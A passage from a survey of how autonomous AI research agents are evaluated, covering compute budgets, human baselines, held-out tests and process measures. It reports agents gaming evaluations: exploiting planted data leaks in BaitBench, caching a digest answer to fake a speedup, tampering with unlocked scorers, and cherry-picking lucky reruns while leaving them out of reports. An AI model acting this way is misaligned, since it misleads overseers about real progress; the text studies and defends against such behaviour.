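Ferreira and colleagues gave the methods they compared equal GPU time. Random search completed an average of 568 trials and TPE completed 317, largely because trials that run out of memory end within 30 seconds. Limiting the number of trials instead would have cut random search's budget roughly in half.

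Chen and colleagues gave each harness the same limit of 100 experiments and counted every one that started on the GPU, including crashes. But harnesses could use fewer, and one GPT-6 Astra harness used 14.7 on average. Harnesses with the same final score can also differ greatly in how quickly they reach it. Four Opus 5 harnesses cut training time to 270 seconds, but they first reached that time after 12, 39, 50 and 99 experiments. With a budget of 20, only one of them would have reached it. A curve of the best score against the budget would show these differences.

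Agents have an advantage when only a few trials are allowed, because a language model can propose sensible values before the first trial. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) allowed five trials on each of 30 research repositories and scored results on a scale where 0 is the starting configuration and 1 is the published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.305, while random search scored −0.034 and TPE scored −0.113.

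This overstates the agents' advantage in two ways. Rodrigues and colleagues point out that in Optuna, a widely used library, TPE chooses its first ten trials at random by default. With that default, five trials would end before TPE had used any results. Huai and colleagues also score the last trial instead of the best one, which is a strange way to judge random search because it doesn't use earlier results to choose later trials.

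A comparison at equal cost would also count the money spent on the language model. Suppose that a GPU costs $3 an hour and that an agent uses $72 of tokens during a 24-hour run. The GPU time costs another $72, so TPE could run for 48 hours on the same $144 budget. The extra day may not improve the result much, since Ferreira and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement after about 300 trials, but it could be used for a second run with a new seed.

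When training is expensive, the agent's tokens are a much smaller share of the total cost. A 90-minute trial on eight GPUs, as in Ning and colleagues' NanoChat task, takes 12 GPU-hours and would cost $36 at the same price per GPU-hour. An agent that needs half as many trials as TPE could then easily be cheaper.

### Human researchers as a baseline

A search baseline can show that a task needed more than tuning, but not how much progress was possible. To find that out, evaluators need people to attempt the same task, which is slow and expensive. Zhong and colleagues name the lack of a human baseline as the main gap in their benchmark, and Chi and colleagues make no claim about human performance.

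METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, is an early example of such a comparison. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with a total of 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high. Those models are long out of date, but the result shows that the time budget can determine whether people or agents score higher.

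A more recent comparison measures agents against months of human progress on training a small language model. Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered only 9.3% of that progress and mostly tuned hyperparameters, according to *NanoGPT-Bench*, a summary on the link aggregator backlist.

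## The view that a gain must hold on data the loop never saw

A recipe that beats random search, TPE and a human expert can still be worse than its score suggests, because all of these comparisons may use the same validation data. A loop that queries one score hundreds of times will tend to find changes that raise it, whether or not they are real improvements. Researchers who worry about this want the reported score to come from a held-out test set.

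Checking this requires three sets of data. The agent trains on the first, the evaluator scores trials on the second (the validation data), and the researchers use the third only after the search has ended. If the scores on the validation data and the third set are close, the gain carries over to new data. If the score on the third set is much worse, part of the gain exists only on the validation data. Researchers can't detect this by rerunning with new seeds, because every rerun uses the same validation data.

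### BaitBench

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) builds three small prediction tasks, each with a known shortcut. The shortcut works on a public test that the agent can query but fails on a hidden one. The instructions closely follow those of autoresearch.

In the entity-overlap task, several rows come from the same source, such as one user or device, and each source appears in both the training data and the public test. In the near-duplicate task, every public test row has four near-copies with the same answer in the training data. In the no-signal task, the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent should report that it cannot do better than 50%.

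The entity-overlap task generates each answer y from the row's features x and its source e:

y = βᵀx + b_e + noise

A model can learn the first term, because the weights β are the same for every source. The offset b_e is random and has nothing to do with the features, so a model can find it only by looking up other answers from the same source. About 40% of the variance in y comes from the features, 40% from the offset and 20% from noise.

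Suppose the total variance is 1. An ideal honest model predicts the first term and misses the rest, so its typical error is √0.6, or about 0.77, on both tests. A program that averages the source's four training answers can estimate the offset with little effort, which lowers its error on the public test to about 0.50. The hidden test contains only new sources, so the program has no training answers to average. Its error there rises to 0.77 if it falls back on the honest model, or to 1.0 if it predicts the overall average.

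This works only because the hidden test has new sources. If the researchers had set aside random rows instead, the hidden test would have contained the same sources, and the lookup would have worked there too. A held-out test therefore has to differ from the validation data in the way real use will.

The group ran seven agents 180 times each and, in half the runs, warned them not to rely on leakage, duplicates or entity overlap. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then judged whether each submitted program was reward hacking.

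| Agent | Without warning | With warning | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% | 20.8% |
| Average | 60.2% | 54.0% | 57.1% |

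Kimi's rate is low partly because more than half of its runs logged no experiments. Among the runs that did, the rate was 46.8%. The task affected the rate even more than the model did. The average was 82.5% for entity overlap, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for the task with no signal.

The warning lowered the average by only 6.2 points, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. The warning had a larger effect on what the agents wrote. In matched pairs of runs where an agent hacked both with and without the warning, the share of runs whose notes called the approach invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5% with the warning, but the agents still submitted the programs.

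On the two tasks with a real signal, the median gap was 1.005 for runs the judges labeled as hacking and 0.012 for the others. The labels are consistent with the gap, but the gap isn't independent evidence for them because the judges saw the hidden scores. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 mostly difficult cases.

The judges' definition also includes ordinary optimization that happens to fit the shortcut. The smallest version of the near-duplicate task has only 20 distinct training points with 50 features each, so even a plain linear model can fit them almost exactly, including the part that doesn't generalize. The 57.1% therefore measures how often the final program depended on the leak, not how often an agent decided to cheat. The agents' notes named the shortcut or questioned the method in 59% of the 681 runs that both judges flagged.

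On the no-signal task, agents often broke the rules by using the forbidden test labels to compare candidate models, but the judges left this out of the count if the final program gained nothing from it.

### A gain from a stored answer

Agents can also exploit the way a program is timed. Li and colleagues tested whether agents could apply lessons from one task to another. One new task was to speed up the calculation of a digest, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a program that stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it once timing began. Its best@3 on the task rose by 0.620, on a scale from 0 to 1, although the calculation was no faster.

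This one result changed the overall finding for Gemini. Across all 19 new tasks, the lessons changed its best@3 by an average of +0.003, which is practically zero. Without the digest task, the average would have been about −0.03.

Secret inputs would not necessarily have exposed the trick. If the evaluator uses the same secret input for the warm-up and the timed run, an answer stored during the warm-up still works in the timed run. The input has to change between the two, so speed tasks may need to hold out a test condition instead of a dataset.

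### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

To prevent such gains, Ning and colleagues keep the scoring outside the editable code and block shell commands that delete, move or overwrite files. As another safeguard, the CIFAR-10 task requires 96% accuracy. One trial trained in 25.165 seconds but reached only 95.956%, so its time did not count. Of the 97 trials, 81 missed the threshold, which suggests that ranking trials by time alone would have rewarded mostly worse models.

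Parameter Golf needs another rule because its final recipe keeps training the model during the evaluation. The program must score each chunk of text before the model trains on it, so the model is never scored on a passage it has already trained on.

The group's audit of edits is a weaker safeguard. For two of the tasks, the group checked which files the agents had changed, but this could miss an edit to a permitted file that affected the score indirectly. The researchers also didn't run the loop without these protections, so their results don't show how much cheating they prevented.

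Atinafu (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, compared agents' behavior with an unlocked and a locked evaluator. When it was unlocked, agents tried to tamper with the calculation or reporting of the score in about half of the episodes. Locking it eliminated the attempts but increased the median running time by 25% to 31%.

Zhong and colleagues found similar problems when they gave agents the original code and data from published scientific benchmarks. In 5 of 12 tasks, agents did things like reporting results on a favorable subset or using test data to choose a model. The researchers then repaired the data splits, hid the test set, and had separate agents score the submissions and audit the runs. The auditors flagged no runs in the main experiment. They had caught every known case from the pilot, which makes this result more credible, but they could still miss a new kind of exploit. Because so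 much changed at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from hiding the test set.

A hidden test doesn't help if its metric is a poor proxy for the goal. A model that achieves fewer bits per byte on web text may still answer questions badly, and measuring bits per byte on hidden text would not reveal this. A hidden test also wouldn't reveal that a paper describes experiments nobody ran.

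### Overusing one validation set

Even with a protected evaluator, a loop can gradually overfit its validation data. Ning and colleagues scored 900 Parameter Golf trials on the same validation text and used it for the final score too. They acknowledge that automated research could speed up overfitting to benchmarks.

The evidence so far suggests that research loops overfit to validation data less than one might expect. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tested agents running Claude Opus on eight datasets. The agents could query a validation score but not see the validation examples. A fresh agent, given only the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, largely reproduced the performance. A description that short can hold little information about the quirks of a validation set, so most of the gain must have come from strategies that work generally.

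The paper also limits the feedback itself, telling the agent only whether each trial beat the previous best. This makes it possible to prove a limit on overfitting for scores between 0 and 1, such as accuracy. At the j-th improvement, the validation score differs from the true score by at most

√( ln(2N / δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of validation examples, δ is the allowed chance of error for that improvement, and N is the number of feedback histories that could have led to it. With 5,000 examples, 50 trials and up to seven improvements, the limit is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. About 14 million histories are possible by then, but the limit grows slowly because it depends on the square root of a logarithm.

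The guarantee is still much too loose for many of the gains that loops report. For instance, the final CIFAR-10 recipe of Ning and colleagues exceeds its required accuracy by 0.008 points.

The agents overfit severely when they had access to the validation data and were told to maximize the score at all costs. Under these conditions, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Evaluators should therefore let agents query the validation score without giving them the validation examples.

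*AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a system of research agents, supports the same advice. When agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, longer searches could make test performance worse. Test performance kept improving when the scoring data was fixed and hidden from the agents. After 24 hours, the solutions the system chose ranked about 4 percentile points below those it would have picked by test score. Choosing with a fresh validation set made little difference, so the paper attributes the remaining gap to noise rather than memorization.

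It may also help to tell agents that a hidden test exists. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote software to detect and divide up passages in recordings of Quran recitation. Some memorized answers outright, but this stopped after they were given one added paragraph disclosing the held-out split. This effect was much larger than that of BaitBench's warning, although the study covered only one task and 12 runs. The held-out data also confirmed a large real gain, with the best program performing about ten times better than the production system it later replaced.

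### Whether planted shortcuts exaggerate the problem

BaitBench puts an easy shortcut in every task, so agents may cheat less often in ordinary research than its 57.1% rate suggests. The group's early experiments support this. Prasad and colleagues first ran the original autoresearch with five agents and saw no cheating, even after adding pressure and setting impossible targets. They suggest that its strict logging and version control helped, as did the open-ended task, which always offers another legitimate small change to try. But they did only a few runs, and the agents in BaitBench cheated despite having nearly the same logging instructions.

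Rates also differ widely between tests with planted shortcuts. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid solution files and exploitable bugs in text games and found an average hack rate of 17.2% across 12 models. GPT-5.4's rate was 8.5% in these games and 50.0% on BaitBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates were 9.5% and 69.4%. The two studies define hacking differently, but differences this large mean neither rate is a fixed property of the model. In the games, agents hacked more often when the task was harder, and explicitly forbidding hacking reduced the rate, but not to zero.

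*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) calls its hacking rates a lower bound because it detects only the use of files planted as shortcuts and misses any other exploit. The rates are a lower bound for hacking on its own tasks, but not necessarily for ordinary work, where there may be no easy shortcut to find.

The best estimate from tasks without planted shortcuts comes from Li and colleagues. A language model reviewed 252 solutions, each the best of three runs for one model on one task, and classified 16 of them (6.3%) as exploiting the evaluation. GPT-5.5 produced 8 of those 16, out of its 36 best solutions. The rate among all runs may be lower, because an exploit raises a run's score and makes it more likely to be the best of three.

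A research loop selects for high scores in the same way, but over many more attempts. If each trial independently had a 1% chance of containing a successful exploit, a run of 200 trials would have an 87% chance of including at least one. If that exploit beat the best score so far, the loop would keep it and build later trials on it.

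## The view that the course of a run should be scored too

Two runs can reach the same held-out score in very different ways. One agent may find a good approach in the first hour and refine it, while the other spends the run breaking and repairing its program. Li and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure this difference, because a developer would have to improve the two agents in different ways.

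The result of a run doesn't always reflect how well the agent worked. *ClawTrack* (2026) rates each step of agents' work on practical tasks. Successful attempts had better ratings on average than failed ones, but the ranges overlapped. Some agents passed after long detours, while another worked well for several turns and then failed because it handed in an output it hadn't checked.

### How the three measures work

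Li and colleagues divide a run into choosing what to try, turning the idea into working code, and responding to the result. Agents must save a version of the code after every iteration, and the evaluator scores each version from 0 to 1. Fixed rules then compute three measures from these scores and the build logs, without a language model judging the quality of the work.

Solution Framing measures how high the best score rises and how early. Let hᵢ be the best score among the first i versions. The formula always covers 20 versions. If a run has fewer, its last best score fills the remaining places, and any versions after the 20th are ignored.

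Solution Framing = ⅓ × (average of h₁ to h₅ + average of h₆ to h₁₀ + average of h₁₁ to h₂₀)

Each of the first ten versions therefore counts twice as much as each of the last ten.

Execution measures whether changes lead to valid results. Each version after the first scores 0 if it doesn't run or gives wrong answers. A valid version scores 1 if no builds failed along the way, 0.85 after one failed build, 0.70 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.50 after four or more. Execution is the average of these scores. Failures that the agent didn't cause, such as a missing compiler, don't count against it.

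Feedback Control measures whether the agent keeps its gains and repairs its setbacks. One part is peak retention, the final score divided by the best score of the run. The other part is recovery. A drop begins when a version scores more than 0.01 below the one before it, and for each drop

recovery = share of the lost score regained / number of versions it took

If the score never returns to its earlier level, the formula uses the highest later score. An agent that tests extra candidates between saved versions loses at most half the credit. Feedback Control is the mean of peak retention and average recovery, or peak retention alone if the run had no drops.

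### Two runs that end at 0.70

Suppose two agents each save six versions of a program, with these scores:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Run B | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The best score so far averages 0.64 over the first five versions in both runs. After that it is 0.70 in run A and 0.75 in run B, so Solution Framing is 0.68 for A and 0.71 for B. Run B scores slightly higher because it found a better program, even though it later lost that program. If every version ran and no build failed, both runs get 1.00 for Execution.

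Run A never drops and ends at its best score, so its Feedback Control is 1.00. Run B ends at 0.70, which is 93% of its peak of 0.75. After the drop from 0.75 to 0.30, the next version regains 0.40 of the lost 0.45, for a recovery of 0.89. After the drop from 0.70 to 0.40, the next version regains the full 0.30, for a recovery of 1. Run B's average recovery is 0.94, and its Feedback Control is also 0.94.

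That is a small penalty for a run that twice lost a large part of its score. The formula penalizes slow repairs much more heavily. If run B had scored 0.20, 0.75, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70, it would have dropped only once but taken three versions to regain its score. Recovery would then be 0.30 and Feedback Control 0.61. The quickest way to recover is to restore the earlier code, so the measure mainly rewards agents for doing so promptly.

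Li and colleagues also publish more detailed diagnostics, which separate the two runs better. Run A's first version scores 86% of the run's best, compared with 27% for run B. Run B's score drops in two of six versions, by an average of 0.38.

### Different weaknesses behind similar scores

These are the results for four of the seven models, with avg@3 as the outcome.

| Model | Outcome | Solution Framing | Execution | Feedback Control |
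|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |
| LongCat 2.0 | 0.572 | 0.478 | 0.888 | 0.928 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the group's main example. Their outcomes are almost equal and their Solution Framing scores are identical, but GPT-5.5 is ahead by 0.069 on Execution and Gemini by 0.062 on Feedback Control. LongCat ranks sixth of the seven models on outcome but first on Feedback Control.

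The weaknesses also differ by type of task. On the CUDA tasks, the seven models averaged 0.370 for Solution Framing, 0.850 for Execution and 0.924 for Feedback Control. Agents had trouble finding a fast GPU program but rarely lost one once they had it. On model development, the averages were 0.985 for Execution and only 0.743 for Feedback Control. Agents could nearly always train a model there, but they often finished below their best result. A developer might respond to the CUDA results with more training on GPU programming, and to the model-development results with a rule that restores the best version before the run ends.

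Noise may explain part of the low Feedback Control on model development. Suppose an agent saves ten versions that all have a true score of 0.60, and the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the ten measured scores will be about 0.65 on average. Li and colleagues measure the final score separately, so it will average 0.60, and peak retention will be about 93% even though the agent lost nothing. Many of the apparent drops will also be noise, since the threshold for a drop is only 0.01.

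DeepSeek V4 Pro is a more convincing case for the view. It had the lowest outcome of the seven models, 0.502, but the best version in each of its runs averaged 0.623. It kept only 80% of its peak, while the other six models kept at least 93%. If the harness had submitted the best version each time, DeepSeek might have moved from last place to fifth. Luck in the best score may again explain some of the gap, but a loss this large is worth fixing, and a table of final scores would not show it.

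### How much the three measures add

Solution Framing uses the same scores as the outcome, so the two are bound to agree somewhat. For each of the four models in the table, Solution Framing is between 83% and 85% of the outcome, so it adds very little to a comparison of models. It may still help in comparing individual runs.

Execution and Feedback Control are less tied to the outcome. However, Feedback Control depends on how many versions an agent saves, as the diagnostics show:

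| Model | Versions scored per run | First score as share of best | Peak retention | Share of versions that begin a drop | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16.0 | 46% | 96% | 6.7% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.6 | 53% | 98% | 8.4% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.1 | 45% | 96% | 13.4% | 0.61 |
| LongCat 2.0 | 5.4 | 58% | 96% | 5.2% | 0.52 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 5.2 | 53% | 93% | 7.7% | 0.53 |
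| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.9 | 64% | 80% | 7.0% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 84% | 99% | 6.9% | 0.32 |

Gemini saved only 2.5 scored versions per run, so it had little chance to get worse. If peak retention was similar in runs with and without drops, the averages imply that about 20% of Gemini's runs had a drop, compared with about 60% of GPT-5.5's. When a drop happened, GPT-5.5 recovered better, scoring 0.61 against Gemini's 0.32. Gemini's higher Feedback Control score therefore does not show that it responds better to bad results. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a short run can score well without demonstrating any recovery. For example, an agent that saves one working version and stops gets the maximum score of 1.00.

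Gemini also ran an average of 7.5 builds before each saved version, while GPT-5.5 ran 0.5. Gemini seems to have done much of its trial and error before saving anything, which would also explain why its first version was usually close to its best. Since the agents decide when to save, the measures partly reflect their saving habits. They also count versions instead of hours, so an agent that works for two hours before saving a good first version gets the same Solution Framing score as one that saves an equally good version after five minutes.

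Feedback Control is also difficult to use with loops like autoresearch. Their keep-or-revert rule prevents the base from getting worse, so the score would always be close to 1. Applying the formula to individual trials instead would make ordinary exploration look like failure to recover. The Parameter Golf run of Ning and colleagues kept 36 of 900 trials, so most of its trials would count as part of a long "drop". For such loops, measuring the number of trials between improvements would make more sense.

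Li and colleagues suggest using the process measures as rewards in training. That would be risky with the current formulas, because an agent could raise its Feedback Control score by saving less often or avoiding bold changes.

### Progress on data the agent cannot see

A process measure also inherits any fault in the score it uses. If the agent is overfitting the validation data, the record of the run will look like steady progress.

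Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* avoids this by measuring progress on a hidden test. In this benchmark of 29 tasks, published in September 2026, agents have 24 hours and see only validation scores. Each time an agent improves its best validation score, the evaluator also scores that submission on the hidden test. The main measure is the average hidden score over the run, weighted by time:

AUARC = Σ rᵢ Δtᵢ / T

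Here rᵢ is the hidden score of the current best submission, Δtᵢ is how long it remained the best, and T is the length of the run. In a 24-hour run, an agent that starts from zero, reaches 0.60 after 2 hours and then stops improving gets 0.55. An agent that starts from zero and takes 18 hours to reach 0.60 gets 0.15, although both deliver the same solution.

Whether that difference should matter depends on the user. Someone who starts a loop in the evening and collects the recipe the next day has little reason to prefer the faster agent. Rankings also depend on the time allowed. GPT-6 Astra had better solutions for about the first three hours, and Claude Fable 5.1 did after that. By hour 22, Fable also led narrowly in AUARC, even though that measure includes Astra's better start.

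Zhang, Yang and Meng (2026), in *Report2Alpha-Bench*, show that visible progress can be badly misleading. They gave four models seven brokerage research reports and asked them to develop stock-picking formulas over seven rounds. Each formula gives every stock a daily score meant to predict its return relative to other stocks. The models could test their formulas on market data from 2022 and 2023. The researchers then used a fixed rule to choose formulas that did well on that data and were not too similar to one another, and scored the chosen set on data from 2024 and 2025.

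The table gives the average Sharpe ratio (return divided by its variability) of the 20 formulas that did best in training. The final score is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Final score | Sharpe ratio in training | Sharpe ratio on test | Share of edits that improved the training result | Similarity of ideas in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.7 | 3.93 | 3.24 | 36% | 0.31 |
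| GPT-6.1 Terra | 56.6 | 3.83 | 2.78 | 34% | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8 | 3.73 | 2.29 | 41% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26.2 | 3.67 | 2.03 | 47% | 0.54 |

The models performed nearly equally on the training data but differed widely on the test. Muse Spark had the highest share of edits that improved on their predecessors in training, but the worst final score. Ranking the runs by how often a change helped would have put the two weaker models above the two stronger ones.

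Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause with process measures for five abilities: understanding the report, writing reliable code, developing hypotheses, generalizing to new data, and staying stable over a long run. They ruled out some explanations. All 28 research plans covered the report's core methods, and only Muse Spark had more than 0.6% of its ideas fail the technical checks. The starting point did not explain the gap either, because a set chosen only from the opening round's formulas scored 31.0, 17.0, 28.1 and 25.5 for the four models, in the order of the table.

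The stronger models tried more varied ideas. Across the 28 runs, the rank correlation between the similarity of ideas within a round and the final score was −0.43. The runs on one report, about finding similar patterns in stock charts, show how variety might help. GPT-6.1 Sol tested the report's method with one part removed at a time, found that several parts made no difference, and moved on to other data. It scored 82.1. DeepSeek mostly tried different parameter values for the original idea, and none of its 123 candidates did well enough in training for the rule to accept.

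This is suggestive, but each model made only one attempt at each report. The correlation also mixes differences between models with differences within them, so something else about the GPT models could explain it. Zhang and colleagues report a stronger correlation, 0.68, between the number of formulas in the chosen set and the score, but part of it is a result of the scoring method. An empty set scores zero, and a combination of unrelated formulas tends to have steadier returns than a single formula. The prompts also contained a lot of advice on research method, including warnings against overfitting, so the scores reflect both the models and that advice.

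### Which process measures go with better results

The closest test on ordinary research loops is *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran six research agents, including autoresearch, on 18 machine-learning tasks, with three runs per task. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and had 100 steps. Across all 324 runs, the researchers compared 12 process measures with the improvement on a held-out test.

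Only four measures had a statistically significant rank correlation with the result:

| Process measure | Correlation with held-out improvement |
|---|---|
| Average of the best validation score so far | +0.784 |
| Step of the first improvement | −0.291 |
| How much the code varied in many directions at once | −0.140 |
| Greatest distance of the code from the starting version | +0.115 |
| Share of steps with a valid result (not significant) | +0.086 |
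| Number of distinct kinds of solution per step (not significant) | +0.012 |
| Tokens used (not significant) | −0.005 |

The strongest measure is close to Solution Framing and has the same problem, since a run with a high final score will usually have a high average too. Zou and colleagues accept that some of the correlation comes from this overlap but argue that the correlation is too large for the overlap alone to explain. They don't show how much correlation the overlap would produce.

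Differences between tasks are probably a bigger problem. The average improvement was about 0.89 on a task where a model has to forget some of its training data and about 0.01 on one of the privacy tasks, while the six agents' averages ranged only from 0.132 to 0.193. Pooling all the runs therefore mostly compares easy tasks with hard ones, and on an easy task an agent will both improve early and finish high. The two weakest significant correlations would also stop being significant after a standard correction for testing 12 measures.

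The share of valid steps, which resembles Execution, did not predict the result. The agent with the fewest valid steps, a tree search from the AI Scientist project, improved the most on average. A loop that tries ambitious changes may well break more often.

With software agents, too, differences between tasks can be mistaken for differences between attempts. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) examined 147,002 records of coding agents to see whether a harness could use early signs of failure to decide when to stop a run. Stopping runs with poor early signs worked better than stopping runs at random, but almost entirely because the predictor identified easy tasks, which kept those runs from being stopped. Telling good attempts from bad ones on the same task contributed almost nothing, between −0.11 and +0.24 percentage points.

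Information about the course of a run can still help control the loop. In the study by Zou and colleagues, autoresearch averaged 0.192 and the tree search 0.193, but autoresearch found its first improvement after about 9 steps and the tree search after about 16. Autoresearch did better on tasks where many small changes help, and worse where few do. The group then built an agent that starts like autoresearch and explores several branches once progress stalls. This agent averaged 0.208. The gain is small given only three runs per task, but a result like this would justify recording the course of a run.

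### A process score beyond outcome and cost

Evaluators already know how a run ended and what it cost. A process score is worth adding if it predicts something important that these two don't. In November 2026, Yan, Wang and colleagues tested this directly in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, though not on research loops.

Their agents had to write a software test that fails because of a known bug and passes once someone fixes it. The agents, three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, could see the bug report and the faulty code but not the fix. They made 1,255 attempts on 158 bugs. The visible outcome was whether the submitted test ran and failed on the faulty code. The hidden outcome was whether the test then passed with the real fix, passed again when repeated, and still failed after an unrelated change to the code.

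Of the 722 tests that ran and failed as intended, only 208 met the hidden standard. The others failed for reasons unrelated to the bug.

A language model then read each attempt and rated it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including whether the test was specific to the bug and how well the agent recovered from mistakes. The judge saw neither outcome. The researchers measured how much the average rating improved a prediction of the hidden outcome:

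added value = AUC(outcome, cost and process score) − AUC(outcome and cost)

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen attempt that met the hidden standard above a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Predictions from the visible outcome and the cost together had an AUC of 0.826. Adding ratings from the judge Qwen3-32B raised it to 0.876, a gain of 0.050 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.095), so about five more pairs out of every 100 were put in the right order. Four smaller Qwen3 judges added between 0.014 and 0.023, and none of these gains was distinguishable from zero. Gemma 3 judges showed the same pattern, with Gemma-3-27B adding 0.049 and its smaller versions at most 0.003.

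Yan and colleagues also gave the prediction eight simple counters. These recorded how often the agent read files, searched, listed folders, ran tests and sent badly formed commands, whether it ever ran its own test, how long the submitted test was, and how many different files the agent had read. The judge's contribution then fell from 0.050 to 0.020, and the paper concludes that the counters recover most of what the judge knows. The full figures do not support this:

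| Already known | AUC without the judge | AUC with the judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.668 | 0.820 | 0.152 |
| Outcome and cost | 0.826 | 0.876 | 0.050 |
| Outcome, cost and eight counters | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.020 |

In this study, the counters raised the AUC by only 0.001, so a team that logged them instead of paying for a judge would have gained almost nothing. The judge's gain shrank because adding the counters to the rest of the information made the prediction worse. The researchers tested each prediction on a software project they had not used to fit it, and the counters probably made it fit the other projects too closely.

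### How far this carries over to research loops

In Yan and colleagues' study, the visible outcome is a weak predictor of the hidden one, so a process score can add a lot. The gain was 0.110 for attempts by the weakest agent, whose visible outcome was the least informative, but only 0.020 and 0.012 for the other two. A research loop reports a numerical score after every trial, and if that score comes from a sound evaluator, a process score has less left to predict. A process score could be more useful where the visible score is misleading, as in the stock-picking study.

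It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the process. The judge could read the submitted test, and its most useful rating measured how specific that test was to the bug. The rating for recovery, the closest equivalent of Feedback Control, had an AUC of 0.517 on its own and added nothing beyond outcome and cost.

Hiding the outcome from a judge would be harder in a research loop. When Yan and colleagues told their judge whether the test had run and failed, the AUC of its ratings rose from 0.728 to 0.831 on the same attempts. A research loop's log contains a score for every trial, so a judge that reads it may largely repeat those scores. An evaluator would have to remove them, but then the judge could no longer tell whether the agent reacted sensibly to a bad result.

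There is also little evidence so far that process scores help in choosing between several attempts at the same task. Across 473 groups of attempts, picking the one with the best process score improved the choice by only 0.006. In a small sample of 46 closely matched pairs, the judge did favor the better attempt more often, 26 times against 9 for the worse one, with 11 ties.

A first test for research loops would need no new experiments, because Li and colleagues already have three runs for each of 252 combinations of model and task. Researchers could use the outcome and cost of one run to predict the average score of the other two, then check whether adding Execution and Feedback Control improves the prediction on tasks they did not use to fit it. These measures should improve it if they capture a lasting strength or weakness of the agent, rather than mostly what happened by chance in one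 run.

A stricter test would run many loops on the same tasks and rerun each final recipe with fresh seeds on held-out data. Researchers would then compare runs within each task, so that easy tasks couldn't produce the correlation. Proponents might reply that process measures exist to diagnose problems and don't need to predict anything, but then the diagnosis should lead to repairs that work. For example, a harness that always restores the best version should help DeepSeek V4 Pro much more than Claude Opus 4.7, which already keeps 98% of its peak.

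## The view that research must yield new and well-supported findings

A loop can improve a recipe without anyone learning why the new version works. Some researchers therefore want evaluators to check whether the system found something new and whether its evidence supports its claims. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that improving a fixed metric leaves out much of research. Someone also has to choose the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, and notice when an approach has failed.

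### Rediscovering an unseen technique

One way to test for discovery is to take a technique people recently published and see whether agents can find something as good without knowing about it. The research institute Epoch AI did this with a test called InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026).

The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way to further train a language model by having it learn from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new method that beat a strong existing baseline.

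On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, and counting only the legitimate part of the improvement, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents had reported more than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and used the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report left them out. Both reports also explained the new mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods behind them. Owen and Bye excluded the gains from reruns, but they had to check every result to find them.

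A low score on this test may not mean that an agent lacks ideas. Even when the researchers gave Fable 5 the SDPO paper, it fell short of the published result. Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper, tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the paper too, and got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO without crediting it. That score is weak evidence that the model can make discoveries, so a test of this kind needs a new target whenever models have learned the old one.

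### Follow-ups to real papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on unsolved problems. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and specified what a successful follow-up would have to show. About half of the problems have no metric to improve. In one of these, the agent has to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate.

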